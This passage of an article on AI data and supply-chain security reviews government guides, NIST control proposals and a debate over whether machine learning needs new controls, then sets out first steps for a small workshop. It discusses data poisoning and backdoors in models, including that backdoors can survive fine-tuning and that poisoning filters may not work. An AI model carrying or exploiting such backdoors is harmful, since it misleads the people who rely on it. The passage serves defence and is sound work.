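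Most of these apply ordinary data security to new material. For the fourth, the agencies recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that shield data while a program uses it. The ninth is easy to overlook in a factory. An old training server may contain several years of service tickets, and deleting the files can leave them recoverable.

The guide then discusses the data supply chain, poisoned data and drift in more detail. One of its less familiar warnings is about metadata, the information that describes a dataset. If somebody removes or alters the note that a column is in millimetres, the model can learn the wrong thing even if every number in the column is correct. The manufacturer should include such notes in the signed release.

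The Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States published the second guide, on AI supply chains, in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. It extends the advice on data to cover models, software, hardware and outside services, and it gives buyers a question to ask about each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?"

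The agencies believe that preventing data risks is often more effective than detecting them. They recommend quarantining outside data, requiring an AI bill of materials and keeping a register of approved model versions. A contract can bar a supplier from training on the customer's data, give the customer audit rights, specify where the data stays and define each party's responsibilities.

Some of the agencies' advice is more optimistic than the evidence supports. They suggest that fine-tuning a model, or pruning it by removing some of its weights, can reduce some poisoning attacks, and they acknowledge that this often worsens performance. However, backdoors have survived fine-tuning in experiments, so a buyer should not rely on it to remove them. The agencies also let each organisation set its own priorities, so the manufacturer still has to choose the responsible people and the evidence,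 as in the six controls above.

### Whether machine learning needs new controls

Writing for the Atlantic Council in 2025, Sherman argued that existing practices such as access controls, continuous monitoring and encryption could reduce many of the risks to AI data. He worries that people who treat AI as entirely new will overlook rules that many organisations have yet to implement. The intrusions at Hugging Face and Mercor support his argument, since stolen credentials were central to both.

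NIST's outline also builds on existing controls. Washington Technology quotes Pillitteri as saying that the planned guidance is "not a rip and replace". The outline covers 11 controls in some detail, all of them already in the catalogue, and leaves their official requirements unchanged. NIST adds guidance to each and fills in one blank, so that organisations scan for weaknesses at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at regular intervals. It lists another 48 existing controls and enhancements that it may add, including one for differential privacy.

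The case for new controls starts with data poisoning and backdoors in neural networks, which Sherman himself treats as exceptions. Most older controls establish who changed something and whether they had permission. A labelling contractor who submits false labels passes all these checks and still poisons the model. Sherman also left AI agents out of his analysis for simplicity. Six of NIST's 11 worked examples are outside the moderate baseline, so a company could meet that baseline without them. NIST has also asked reviewers to suggest controls that the catalogue lacks.

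Kurt Gödel showed that formal systems of mathematics have unavoidable limits, and in June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends his logic to AI. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems instead of relying on a single approval before release.

Sherman's view is convincing for break-ins and theft, and a company that hasn't limited its administrator accounts should do so before worrying about new categories. For poisoning, the main problem is a lack of methods that work, which a new entry in the catalogue would not fix. A control could require companies to "filter out poisoned data", but given the results of the Phantom Transfer experiments, an auditor could confirm only that the filter had run, not that it had removed the poisoned data.

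The manufacturer can choose requirements that somebody can check. For example, it can require that a second contractor relabel a sample, that no supplier provide more than a set share of the data, and that engineers compare models trained with and without each supplier's contribution. These rules fit under existing headings. Under NIST's guidance on quality metrics, for instance, organisations should not deploy a model that misses the targets they have set. The manufacturer only has to include the share of real breakdowns the model catches among its targets, since overall accuracy can hide a failure on rare cases.

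### Where a small organisation should start

A workshop with 15 employees and one part-time IT technician might rent a failure-prediction service and use a chatbot that can search its shared folders. It couldn't implement the moderate baseline or most of the overlay.

The technician should first list every AI system, its supplier, the data it uses, and the people and programs that can read or change that data. For a company of this size, the list may fit on one page. Without it, the technician could forget a dataset and leave it unprotected. The list will also show which supplier to call after a breach.

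The technician then tightens access by closing old accounts, replacing shared ones, turning on two-step login and removing passwords from any folder the chatbot can search. These steps require no knowledge of machine learning, and they also limit the damage from ordinary break-ins.

The workshop then needs a copy of its data, and of any model it owns, that no everyday account can delete. One hash per file is enough at this scale, and a Merkle tree would be wasted effort. The technician should restore the copy once to check that it works.

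After that, the workshop should take data only from suppliers it knows, in formats that can't run code. It should also follow NSA's advice to avoid web-crawled data if it lacks the resources to check that data. When it renews the contract for the prediction service, it should ask the supplier how soon it will report a breach and whether it trains on customers' data.

Finally, a person should approve anything expensive or dangerous that an AI system recommends, and technicians should continue to inspect safety-critical parts on fixed dates, whatever the model predicts. This rule takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save, but it is the only one of these measures that still helps when poisoned data has got past all the others.

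The workshop can postpone private training and sharded models, probably permanently if it never trains a model itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise accepts that training several models to compare their answers may be impractical where the risk is low. With so few staff, the owner can be the second person who approves changes. Twice a year, the owner and the technician should go through the list together, try to log in with a closed account, and write down the date and the result.
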